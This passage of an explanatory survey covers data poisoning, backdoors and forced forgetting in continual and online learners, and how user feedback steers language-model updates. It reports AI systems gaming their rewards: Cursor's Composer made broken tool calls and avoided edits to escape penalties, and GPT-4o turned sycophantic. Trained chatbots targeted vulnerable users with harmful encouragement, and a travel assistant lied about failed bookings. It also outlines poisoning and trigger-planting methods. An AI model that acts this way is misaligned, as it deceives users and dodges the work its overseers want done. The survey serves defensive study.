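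These results are more consistent with Margiotta and colleagues' analysis than they seem. In the linear model, the student's weights also change smoothly as the attack gets stronger. The jump appears only in accuracy, because a small change in an output can flip its sign and make a right answer wrong. Perplexity has no such threshold. An online learner that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to replace a tool, can therefore fail suddenly even when its weights drift gradually.

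Finding the threshold in advance is hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants to alter one prediction and can only change labels in a fixed dataset. They prove that calculating how much poisoning the prediction can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. This means no known method can calculate it efficiently for every large dataset, though the researchers can compute upper and lower limits.

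Bose and colleagues compute an upper limit on the long-run average damage an attacker can do to a linear classifier by poisoning 1% to 5% of the examples in its data stream. The attacker sees every past version of the model and chooses each poisoned example in response. None of the attacks the researchers tried exceeded the limit. They leave deep networks to future work.

### Models that adapt without labels

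Some deployed image classifiers update themselves on unlabeled inputs, which is called test-time adaptation. One method, TENT, adjusts the weights to make the model more confident about the images it receives. An attacker can submit images that make the model more confident in wrong answers, without having to falsify any labels. Everyone who shares the model then gets worse results.

Su and colleagues thought that earlier studies had exaggerated this risk by letting attackers see other users' images or the model's current weights. Their attacker knows only the weights the model was released with and the answers to its own queries. It trains a copy of the changing model on these answers, then uses the copy to design its images. The table shows the error on ordinary users' images in a standard test that adds blur, noise and other corruptions to small photographs. The last column gives the worst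 result from seven attacks.

| Method | Error without attack | Error under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | No updates to attack |
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Without an attack, adaptation more than halved the error. Under attack, TENT did much worse than a model that had never adapted, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their advantage. Both average their weights over many updates, so a single poisoned batch has less effect.

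Keeping the current weights secret gave little protection. Against TENT, the strongest attack caused 73.9% error when the attacker used its own copy of the model and 73.6% when it used the real weights.

Whether TENT does better than a frozen model also depends on the task. On a larger set of photographs, the frozen model's error rate was 82.1%. TENT's was 63.5% without an attack and 78.0% under the strongest one, which was still slightly better than not adapting. On a third set, with 100 kinds of object, TENT's error rate was 60.3% even without an attack, compared with 46.2% for the frozen model.

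A high error rate might alert the operator. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that may be harder to notice because it affects only images carrying a chosen mark. About 90% of the marked images received the attacker's label, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. The attacker knew the model's weights at release but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attacker's images had to be in the same batch as the victim's, so this is evidence that an attacker can control one update, but not that the control lasts.

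In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates, so a malicious device can affect the model that all the others use. Nwokoye and colleagues cite work in which a few malicious participants severely compromised a shared intrusion detector. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated models that adapt at test time, and cites experiments on ordinary test-time adaptation in which a few poisoned inputs did substantial damage. Margiotta and colleagues' formula for a partly poisoned stream is somewhat reassuring here, because a server with its own clean data reduces the attacker's share. But the formula's limit for plausible labels doesn't apply when a malicious device sends the server an altered weight update directly.

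## Attacks that make a learner forget or carry a hidden trigger

An attacker can damage a learner's old ability with new data that looks unrelated to it. Training on a new task reduces performance on earlier ones even without an attack, and small changes to the new examples can make this forgetting much worse.

### Changing one input

In the two-weight model, task A has the input (1, 1) and target 1. Training on task B moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and left task A with an error of 0.5. Suppose an attacker changes B's input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and leaves its target at 0.

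The model's first prediction for the altered input is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Each gradient step moves the weights along the input, so w₁ falls twice as fast as w₂. The prediction reaches 0 once w₁ has fallen by 0.6 and w₂ by 0.3, leaving the weights at (−0.1, 0.2). The model's prediction for A is then 0.1 instead of 1, so its error on A has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, while it fits the altered B perfectly.

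The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If the attacker sets the second number of B's input to c, A's final error is

0.5 + c / (1 + c²)

The error is 0.9 at c = 0.5 but only 0.1 at c = −0.5. A random change, equally likely to go either way, would leave the average error at 0.5, so the attacker needs to know something about what the model has already learned.

An operator who checks only the new task would miss this. If the test examples come from the same altered data, the error on B is zero. On unaltered B data it is 0.1, which could pass for ordinary imperfect learning. The next table adds some of the protective methods described earlier, again giving the old behaviour and B's loss equal weight.

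| Protection | Error on A, clean training | Error on A, altered training | Error on clean B, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| EWC, diagonal penalty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Distillation on the new input | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Replay of A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With EWC, the attack doubles the error on A. It also lowers the error on a clean B from 0.25 to 0.17, so a test of the new task would make the poisoned update look better than a clean one. Distillation has a similar weakness, because the attacker has altered the input on which it compares the old and new models. Replay preserves A, but the only weights that fit both A and the altered B are (−1, 2), which predict −1 for a clean B. The error therefore appears on the new task, where an operator with clean test data would see it.

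### Erasing an old task

Early attacks targeted learners that rely on a penalty to protect old abilities. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020), Umer, Dawson and Polikar used handwritten digits to plant a backdoor in a model protected by EWC. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, but must poison several tasks and mark the images the model receives in use. The old ability fails on the marked images. Umer and Polikar later extended the approach to learners that generate their own replay data, in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021).

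*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that no longer needs a mark. The attacker has the model from before the new task and the data for every task, and makes small changes to the new task's images. The model learned five tasks in sequence, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way.

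With EWC and clean data, the model kept 90.3% accuracy on the first task. When the attacker targeted that task, accuracy on it fell to 60.1% even with EWC, below the 80.6% kept by a model trained on clean data with no protection. The other old tasks stayed above 93%, and the new task fell only from 97.0% to 96.2%. The average over all five tasks fell from 94.8% to 88.0%, which greatly understates the loss on the first task.

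The attack was much less effective when each task contained a different pair of digits. EWC kept only 43.2% accuracy on the first pair even with clean data, and the attack lowered this to 38.3%. Scores on the other pairs rose and fell unpredictably, which Han and colleagues attributed to digits such as 1 and 7 sharing many features.

Han and colleagues argue that operators would miss such attacks because these learners discard their old data, leaving nothing to test the old tasks with. But operators could keep a small private test set for each old task, which would have revealed the 30-point loss.

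In Li and Ditzler's *PACOL* (2023), which builds on their 2022 attack, the attacker also leaves every label correct. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because the harmful change is in the images. The attacker still needs the trained model and data from more than one task.

### Working without the old data

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can make a model forget old tasks without having their data. The attacker has the model's current weights and the new task's data, but doesn't know which method protects the old abilities. From the weights, the attacker can reconstruct rough stand-ins for the old images. In one test, the attack caused about 29 points of forgetting with these stand-ins, compared with 28 with the real images.

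The table shows results for EWC on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which the model learned ten at a time. Abbasi and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 10% or 30% of its full range. The "cautious" attacker also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task, while the "reckless" one doesn't. Forgetting is the average number of points lost on old tasks since the model learned them.

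| Change to the new images | Forgetting, 10% limit | New-task accuracy, 10% limit | Forgetting, 30% limit | New-task accuracy, 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 68.3% | 5.2 | 68.3% |
| Random | 5.1 | 67.0% | 12.2 | 57.5% |
| Cautious attack | 9.5 | 58.8% | 24.7 | 42.2% |
| Reckless attack | 12.6 | 51.0% | 29.1 | 25.5% |

Small random changes did no harm, as in the two-weight model, while chosen changes of the same size roughly doubled the forgetting. But even the cautious attack lowered new-task accuracy by 26 points at the larger limit. An operator with clean test images might notice the drop, although it is hard to know what accuracy to expect on a task that is new to the model.

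Whether the attack does more damage to old tasks or new ones depends on the learner. With a newer method called ANCL, the cautious attack at the 10% limit mainly impaired learning of the new task, cutting its accuracy from 81.5% to 61.7% while raising forgetting only from 0.1 to 0.9 points. Strengthening EWC's penalty weakened the attack a little but also hurt the model's overall performance.

These experiments covered only penalty-based methods. Vanderbilt University's *BrainWash* (2025), a later summary of the work, reports that the attack also significantly reduces the performance of methods that use replay.

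### Poisoning one task without seeing the model

An attacker who supplies one batch of data may know nothing about the model or the other tasks. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, using ordinary image corruptions such as blur and leaving the labels correct.

The stronger attack corrupts every image in half of the new classes. The model can then tell the classes apart by detecting the corruption, without learning as much about what the objects look like. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes, after an attack on the third of five tasks. The sequential learner used distillation on the new task's images to preserve its old abilities.

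| Training | Earlier classes | Poisoned task | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All classes together, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| In sequence, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| In sequence, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

When the model trained on all the classes together, the poison damaged only the classes in the poisoned task. When it trained on them in sequence, the poison also damaged classes learned before and after that task. This agrees with the two-weight example, where keeping A's data in training confined the damage to B.

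The sequential learner's operator could easily miss the problem, because developers often set aside part of the incoming data for testing, and that part contains the same corruptions. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy looked reasonable on this test data but was much lower on clean images. In one experiment, strengthening the protection reduced the damage to later tasks by about 40% but more than doubled the damage to earlier ones.

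The attacker needs to control most of the batch. Corrupting 80% of the images in the affected classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. Storing clean examples of earlier tasks also made the attack less effective. EWC's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18.2% on clean data and 14.8% after the attack, so its results there are weak evidence about poisoning.

### Turning replay against the learner

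Replay protects old abilities only if the replayed examples are correct and the system chooses them well. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) attacked learners that train a generator to imitate each task's data. Their attacker alters a small part of the current task's data. It can't access the victim's models or the replayed data, so it trains stand-in models of a similar design.

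Some of the altered images have a wrong label and a trigger that varies from image to image. The classifier learns to give the wrong answer only when a trigger is present, so it still does well on clean images. In one experiment, its accuracy on the first task was close to 100% while that task lasted. But the generator copies the data imperfectly, reproducing the wrong labels without the triggers.

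In later tasks, the learner replays ordinary-looking images with wrong labels, and training on them overwrites the right answers. By the time the damage appears, the operator no longer has the original data. The attack increased forgetting on four standard datasets.

The attack depends on the generator failing to copy the trigger. A fixed white square didn't work as a trigger because the generators reproduced it. In a digit experiment, simply flipping a quarter of the labels was too easy to notice, since accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards.

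*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) considers an insider who can't change any data, labels or weights but controls which stored examples the learner replays. The insider can see the labels and a record of how badly the model did on each example. The insider must keep the number of replayed examples the same and the mix of classes close to normal, because an auditor may check both.

They tested four replay methods on four image datasets. When they used KL divergence to measure the closeness of the mix, the learners lost 36% to 53% of their final accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the best method, ER-ACE, fell from 65.2% to 34.2%, and its forgetting rose from 15.2 to 56.9 points. Larger or newer networks gave little protection. On CIFAR-100, one such network scored 51.7% without the attack and 27.9% with it.

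The change in class mix alone seems too small to explain so much damage. The learner replayed 50 images at each step. With ten equally common classes, swapping one image for one from another class would use about 4% of the allowed divergence. The attack on ER-ACE used at most about 1% of the allowed divergence in 95% of steps, so the recorded mix hardly changed. The insider also chose images within each class, but favouring the ones the model found hardest, with no limit on the class mix, raised accuracy to 68.6%. The combined procedure harmed the learner, but the experiments don't establish why.

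Sharshar and colleagues also ran three of the earlier attacks on a basic replay learner with CIFAR-10, which gives a rare comparison under similar conditions.

| Attack | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 55.1 |
| Li and Ditzler's 2022 attack | 19.6% | 66.3 |
| PACOL | 15.8% | 68.7 |
| BrainWash | 25.5% | 75.4 |
| Amnesia | 29.3% | 82.7 |

Amnesia caused the most forgetting of the four attacks but left the highest final accuracy. The other attacks presumably also stopped the model from learning some tasks well, so it had less to forget. Ranking attacks by forgetting alone would therefore understate PACOL's damage. Amnesia was also the only attack that had to stay within limits that an auditor could check.

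### Why a backdoor might fade

A model learns a backdoor, so later training can make the model forget it. Once the attacker's marked examples stop arriving, nothing in the data reinforces the link between the trigger and the wrong answer, and each update may change the weights it depends on. A system that keeps learning might therefore lose a backdoor that a frozen model would keep indefinitely.

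In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three existing types of ordinary backdoor in an image classifier during the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. All three worked at first but failed after the model learned two or three new tasks. The 2020 backdoor by Umer and colleagues kept working as the model learned new tasks, but their attacker could renew it by poisoning several of them.

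They then designed two longer-lasting backdoors, which both try to limit how much later training disturbs them. One is placed in the parts of the network that matter most to the task the attacker controls. These parts tend to change little during later training. In one experiment, their weights changed by an average of 0.05 over the later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen parts. When the researchers put the backdoor in random parts instead, it began to fail at the next task.

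EWC limits changes to the same kind of weights, so it can preserve a backdoor along with the abilities it is meant to protect. The new backdoors also survived with replay methods, which let the weights change more freely.

On CIFAR-10 with distillation, the two new backdoors worked on 90% and 92% of marked images on average over the five tasks. The ordinary backdoors averaged 73% to 75%, even though they failed in the later tasks. Across all the image datasets and learning methods, the backdoor placed in important parts of the network succeeded about 90% of the time, with a low of 82%. It usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a few points. Two existing defences hardly reduced its success, though the researchers had adjusted the attack to evade them.

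The trigger could also be a real object. With an orange ball in the photograph, the classifier gave the attacker's answer in 82% to 86% of cases. In a test on text, adding a baseball player's name to hockey posts made a classifier label them as baseball 93.4% of the time, averaged over ten tasks. Some of that success may come from the name itself, because a clean classifier could also treat it as evidence of baseball. The success rate was lowest in the last task, at 85%, so this backdoor might have faded further over a longer sequence.

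These attackers have more power than someone who only contributes data. One backdoor requires tampering with the training code that the developer uses for every task. The other requires control over the training of one task, which a supplier of pretrained weights might have, but the backdoor then survives untampered training on the remaining tasks. These results show that a backdoor can survive later updates, but they don't show that a user could plant one by submitting examples to a deployed system.

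### Blocking what the model learns next

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, write that existing attacks on continual learners all target stability, by making the model forget. Their attacks target plasticity instead, altering one batch of training data so that the model learns either that batch or a later one less accurately. They give the example of an attacker who stops a cancer detector from learning to recognise a newly discovered type of cancer.

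The claim about earlier work is too broad, because Pawlak and colleagues had already reported damage to later tasks, including the 14-point drop on later classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Kluss and Bunzel's attacks do add the ability to target a particular future class.

They ran 4,480 simulations with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using three learning methods and adding one class at a time. In the simplest attack, the attacker labels images of one class as a class the model hasn't been trained on yet. For example, the attacker might label 2s as 9s before the real 9s arrive. This reduced accuracy on the later digit by up to 62 percentage points, and on a later CIFAR-10 class by up to about 40 points.

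Another attack labels images of a future class as an earlier one. On the digits, it worked best when the poisoned class came first and the targeted class last, lowering accuracy by 60 points. On CIFAR-10, its effect on new learning varied across the three methods, but it increased forgetting in all of them.

The less visible attacks gave mixed results. Small changes to the images of a new class could reduce accuracy on clean images of that class to nearly zero. But when the attacker changed only an earlier class and left the next one clean, accuracy on the next class often fell only slightly. One version even improved accuracy on the next class in five of eight cases with one of the methods. Another lowered it by at most about 10%, but lowered accuracy on the altered class by up to 70%.

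The strongest evidence that an attacker can block future learning comes from batches in which every example has the wrong image or label. An operator who looked at a few examples would probably notice the errors. The effect is also closer to intransigence than to a permanent loss of plasticity, since the network might still learn the class well from enough correct examples.

### How close the experiments come to real systems

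None of these studies attacked a deployed system. Apart from the text classifier, they used standard image datasets and mostly small networks. Most of the models learned between five and 20 tasks with clear boundaries, and the attacker often controlled all the data for one task. A deployed learner may receive a mixed stream of data from thousands of users, with no clear boundaries between tasks.

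The attacks generally weaken as the attacker controls a smaller share of the training data. Abbasi and colleagues found that poisoning a smaller part of the new task caused less forgetting. In a sequence of 20 smaller tasks, poisoning the tenth caused 17.5 points of forgetting and poisoning the twentieth caused 14.0, compared with about 1 to 2 points after clean training. The attack still worked late in the sequence, but the attacker had to supply a whole task each time.

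Some real systems come closer to these conditions than others. A factory that starts making a new product may train its inspection model on a single batch of images from one supplier. If the factory has discarded its images of older products, a malicious supplier would be in much the same position as Pawlak and colleagues' attacker. A service that mixes each user's data with everyone else's would be harder to attack this way.

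For large language models, the evidence is less direct. Models can stop refusing requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, which shows that ordinary-looking data can erase a particular behaviour, but the researchers in those experiments controlled all the training data. An attacker contributing to a live stream would have to produce the same effect with only part of the data, while other users' examples changed the model in different ways.

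## User feedback as a way to steer updates

Ordinary users can influence a language model's updates most easily through feedback. Users of a chatbot or coding assistant can accept a suggestion, rate an answer or complain about one. Some developers turn these reactions into a reward, a number that determines which outputs training makes more likely. If everyone shares one model, each person's reactions slightly change the answers that everyone else gets.

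### From a reaction to a reward

Accepted and rejected suggestions are the simplest case. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

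0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing below that threshold. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to reject.

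Ratings are much rarer. Users left heart reactions on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these reactions to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how likely a response is to receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot on those predictions, so hearts from a few users could affect answers that nobody had rated.

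A follow-up message can also become a reward. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a 2026 paper on this method, the model scores its own earlier answer twice, with and without the user's next message in view. The signal for each word is

log(probability with the message / probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user wants only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user repeats the instruction. If the first unwanted word had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.05 after it, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes that word less likely. The formula has no term for whether the complaint is justified. A user who objects to a correct answer could therefore push the model away from it, if the model tends to give way to objections.

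It is also unclear how widely a correction should apply. The user who wanted a one-word answer has not asked for one to every question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central problem, because the same message may support different changes under different conditions, or no lasting change.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and calculates a change to all the weights. Before release, the team checks the new version for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. The whole cycle takes about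 five hours.

The short cycle keeps training on-policy or nearly so, which tends to reduce forgetting. Another reason for the short cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that data from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

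Training also taught Composer two things that Cursor didn't want. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or work in a terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples received no reward or penalty. If an attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward for trying is −0.6, which is worse than the result of making an invalid call.

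Discarding a broken call doesn't directly teach the model anything. But penalties for failed attempts make attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed the reward by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than trying.

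The second unwanted behaviour Composer learned was to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits themselves, so Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A question is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking never became worse than editing. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though they don't give the new formula.

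Both faults arose because the model could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab's reward deliberately includes a similar option, scoring zero when Tab shows nothing. A programmer who is typing may not want a suggestion, while someone who gives Composer a task wants it done.

This is the company's own account of its product. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for the gains, and don't say how many users encountered either fault. If the first gain was measured as a share of the edits made, a model could also achieve it by avoiding difficult edits, so the figure means little without the editing rate. The description of the faults is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent them.

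Cursor has since moved to larger models, including Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk about Cursor's models, reports that product feedback still feeds into training.

### What Tay did and didn't learn

Composer's faults were unintentional. The best-known case of deliberate abuse is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. People often cite Tay as a system that its users poisoned. Microsoft's first statement encouraged this view by calling Tay a machine learning project and adding, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

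Users abused Tay. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to exploit the bot's "commenting skills". But users could make Tay repeat a phrase without changing its parameters. In *TayAndYou*, Stephen Merity argued that Tay's training data had been toxic from the start. He found that many of the tweets that drew the most attention were almost exact copies of older tweets, including a reply from a month earlier.

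Merity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning. No details of the model were public, so he was inferring this from its tweets and couldn't rule online learning out. Tay shows that users will organise to attack a public chatbot, but it is weak evidence that they can poison one through its updates.

### A flattering update without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI updated the model through occasional releases rather than online learning, but used the same kind of user feedback.

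The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even a fairly small weight on user ratings might be enough to favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the main reward alone, but if user ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

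OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

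How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, adds that one version won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. If that is right, users' approval served first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. Tests based on what users like can't reliably catch a fault that appeals to them.

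### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions measured this effect more clearly. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts. They compared the versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
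|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often left a heart as they finished a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye to users who hadn't finished, and repeated it at every turn. Both trained versions of Meta's chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because of a quirk in the reward. Composer's reward also had a quirk, which had taught it to ask more questions.

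The 28% increase is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 19%. Both calculations treat prompts as independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data hardly helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this bias, but safety scores still fell in both trained versions.

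### Planting false knowledge with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers could exploit such a system. The attacker wants the model to treat an invented animal, called a wag, as real, but can't submit a false statement as training data. So the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two replies, one describing the wag and the other denying that it exists. When the model gives the reply describing the wag, the attacker votes for it.

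The coin flip matters because a vote can reinforce only an answer that the model gives. If the false answer appears in a fraction p of attempts, training has roughly 1 − p of room to make it more likely. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the average push per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when the false answer appears 1% of the time. In practice, the coin-flip prompts produced the false answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with a Qwen model and 68% with Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main results.

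Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker's feedback and mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. After training the model on this mix, they asked it to choose between a true and a false statement about the wag, without the coin-flip instruction. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5%. When the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt, the figure was 65%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%.

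Random guessing between two statements would give 50%, so the basic attack mostly removed the model's confidence in the right answer. The version with the added question had a somewhat larger effect. For fake financial news, the model chose the false statement 80.7% of the time, up from 34%.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the fake news, the model returned to its earlier answers in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned in a preliminary experiment, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs switched off the check that confirms a website's identity, which would let an attacker intercept data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier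 than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

Ordinary feedback didn't dilute the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. In the linear model of poisoning described earlier, however, the attacker's share of the data largely determines how far the learner moves. The difference probably arises because honest labels in that model directly correct the false ones, whereas almost nobody else giving feedback to a chatbot votes on the attacker's subject. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary examples push the weights in unrelated directions.

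These results don't show that one person could do the same to a commercial chatbot. The experiments used small models, and companies may filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't test. Hundreds of similar coin-flip requests from one account would be easy to notice. The result also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues report only 11% for the two-way questions and 5% for open answers with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a proof that an attacker who adds data to a fixed set of preferences may need to add a lot.

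### How far the same safeguards can serve

Attackers vote strategically to change what other people get, but honest users can also train a model to flatter them by voting for what they like. A model can exploit its reward even when nobody's feedback is misleading, as Composer did when Cursor discarded its broken tool calls. These causes can also combine, as they did at Meta, where honest users liked friendly farewells and training on that preference produced unwanted goodbyes.

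Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a small minority of users can steer a model's updates. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement in conversations resembling therapy. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving other users appropriate advice. The simulated users weren't attackers, but the same ratings from attackers would have had the same effect on training.

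Some safeguards work against only one of the three causes. Limiting how much feedback one account can contribute makes an attack harder, but it would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, which reflected the ratings of many people. Penalising broken tool calls fixed a flaw in Composer's reward but would not stop a malicious voter.

Other safeguards can help with all three. A developer can give enough weight to rewards that don't depend on users' approval, test each version for specific unwanted behaviours, release it to a few people first and keep the old version ready to restore. These measures don't require knowing why the model changed, but the tests must cover the behaviour that changed. General knowledge scores didn't reveal the false beliefs in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues'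 models.

Filtering the feedback is less reliable. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In one simulation, a travel assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped these lies, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker can also make filtering harder by supplying examples one at a time, whereas a developer can inspect a complete fine-tuning dataset at once.

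Training a separate version for each user would stop one person's votes from affecting the model everyone else uses. But it would not reduce flattery, and Williams and colleagues expect it to make the targeting of vulnerable users worse. The shared safeguards are therefore worth having against all three causes, but developers still need to limit accounts to deter attackers and repair the reward when a model exploits it.

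### Faults that simulations hide

Developers who train on real feedback have a good reply to these worries. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and there may be no one to object, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done. Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempt to exploit the reward therefore becomes, in effect, "a bug report". Models may also behave differently in simulations. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and try tricks there to get a better reward.

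The GPT-4o case partly supports this reply, since within days wider use exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the thumbs-up ratings had helped to cause that problem, and users in the A/B test had seemed to like the result. Cursor's team caught the drop in Composer's editing by monitoring how often the model edited, not by trusting the reward. Jackson and colleagues' argument applies only if the reward captures what users really want, and both of Composer's faults arose because its reward didn't.

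Live feedback is most useful for faults that people notice quickly and can report separately from the reward. For example, a programmer will soon complain if an assistant keeps asking needless questions. But if the programmer accepts a working program with its security check switched off, that acceptance rewards the fault, and the programmer may not learn of it until someone intercepts the data.

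## Telling an attack from a real change in the world

An online learner could resist every attack on its data by refusing to update, but then it would be a frozen model. The argument that no learner can be both safe and adaptable has three premises:

1. A useful learner must follow real changes in the world.
2. An attacker can produce data that look like a real change.
3. The learner has no evidence except its data stream.

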